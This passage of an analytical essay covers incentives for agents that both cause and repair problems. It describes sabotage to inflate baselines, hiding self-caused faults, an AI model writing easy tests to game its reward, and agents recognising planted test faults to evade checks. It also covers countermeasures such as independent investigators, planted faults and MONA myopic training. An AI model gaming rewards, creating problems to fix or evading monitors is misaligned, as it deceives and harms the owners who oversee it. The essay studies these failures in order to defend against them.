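Allowing for bad luck requires an estimate of how many problems would have occurred anyway. If the agent can influence this baseline, it may create problems to raise it. Suppose the owner of the machine in the two-state model counts problems for a year of 1,000 steps, then pays 10 for each problem fewer than that in the second year. An honest agent has about 48 problems in the first year. If it then installs the free filter, it has about 24 in the second and earns about 230. A dishonest agent creates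 500 problems in the first year, at a cost of about 1,400 in extra work, then goes back to waiting and earns about 4,500.

Updating the baseline every year also discourages honest prevention. Once the filter has lowered the count to 24, keeping it in place earns nothing further, because the next year's baseline is 24. Owners do better with a baseline that the agent had no part in setting. The photograph model, for example, kept its first boxes accurate as long as it had to beat a separate program's answers. The refrigerant plants, in contrast, had some influence over the past output that set their allowance.

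A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. If the machine ages and its natural rate of problems doubles to one in ten idle steps, the honest agent has about 91 problems a year and looks careless against a baseline of 48. The owner could compare the agent with colleagues who look after similar machines, since all the machines age. But the agent can then gain by damaging a colleague's machine, and the group can gain by agreeing that nobody will install a filter.

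Researchers can also estimate statistically how many problems prevention averted, as Healy and Malhotra did by comparing counties and years. Even with more than 9,000 observations, their margin of error ran from less than a quarter of the central figure to almost twice it. A government can use such methods to show that flood control is worth the money, but an owner can't use them to work out how many breakdowns one mechanic prevented last year.

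### Separate investigators and planted problems

An agent that repairs problems and also counts and explains them can hide the ones it caused. Having someone else count and investigate the problems removes that advantage, as long as the investigator gains nothing from the number of repairs. A constable outside MacDaniel's gang exposed it, and in Ragusa other firefighters noticed how often the volunteer crews were going out. A software owner can likewise let one system repair outages and have another system or a person read the logs.

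Paying an investigator for each culprit found would recreate the incentive that the London thief-takers had, so a flat salary is safer. Close monitoring can also make people hide more. One firm studied by Repenning and Sterman appointed "compliance managers" to make engineers follow a new process. At another, engineers who had too little time for a new process worked around it, which confirmed their managers' belief that they needed closer monitoring.

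Fire services use screening and investigation to combat arson by their own members. NVFC's 2015 report recommends ways for departments to prevent it, and checking applicants' criminal records is an obvious first step. But these checks can catch only people with a record, and the fire chiefs' association says most firefighter arsonists started after they joined. Police, state fire marshals or a department's own staff investigate suspicious fires. Investigators who belong to the department, as John Orr did, may be looking into colleagues.

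Nobody seems to have measured whether screening reduces arson by firefighters. The fall in South Carolina's arrests in the 1990s followed a campaign of warnings, and it had other possible explanations. Arrests are so rare that a proper test would be difficult. At the rough national rate of 9 arrests per 100,000 firefighters a year, a state with 20,000 firefighters would have about two a year. Even if screening halved that number, the effect might take a decade to detect.

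An owner who suspects that an agent hides problems or has stopped looking for them can secretly plant some. Suppose the owner plants 20 harmless faults in a system, and the agent reports 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If the real faults are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the agent found about 60% of the real ones too, so there were probably about 50. The planted faults also make an agent that reports nothing look negligent instead of successful.

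Planted faults also make it safer to reward repairs. The owner knows which faults it planted, so it can reward the agent for fixing those and reward all other work according to the system's condition. The agent can't earn more repair rewards by breaking something, because the owner didn't plant that fault. Incident-Arena, the test of outage agents, works almost this way.

Planting faults works only as long as the agent can't recognize them. Otherwise it could fix the planted faults and neglect the rest, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues behaved badly only with the few users who rewarded bad advice. Planted faults that resemble real ones are harder to recognize but more likely to do damage, especially in a live service or a hospital. An owner could plant faults in a copy of the system instead, but the agent would have to be unable to tell the copy from the real system.

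### Limiting how far ahead the reward reaches

A learning agent can learn to cause a problem and then fix it only if training credits the damage with the later reward. Developers of AI systems can break this link without knowing which problems the agent might create. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose training each step only on the reward for that step, which includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step is a good idea for the future. This trains the agent to look only one step ahead and leaves long-term planning to the overseer.

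In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write easy tests, because the reward for passing also reinforced the choice of tests. This resembles spoiling a first answer to improve on it later. Under MONA, the overseer judged the tests on their own merits, so the model no longer gained by making them easy. SCoRe, the self-correction method described earlier, also credited each answer only with its immediate reward, and its first answers stayed accurate.

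The method limits prevention as well as sabotage. Changing a belt takes work now but prevents a breakdown months later, so an agent that learns only from immediate rewards will do it only if the overseer approves. The agent will also miss useful long-term plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If the overseer is more impressed by a quick recovery than by a month without breakdowns, the agent will learn the same preference.

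The overseer also has to judge each step before seeing how it turns out. If the overseer approves the change that caused an outage only after the agent has repaired the outage, the change is still rewarded for the repair that followed. Selection between agents can also reward earlier steps for later results, as it did in the groups of learners that Krueger and colleagues tested.
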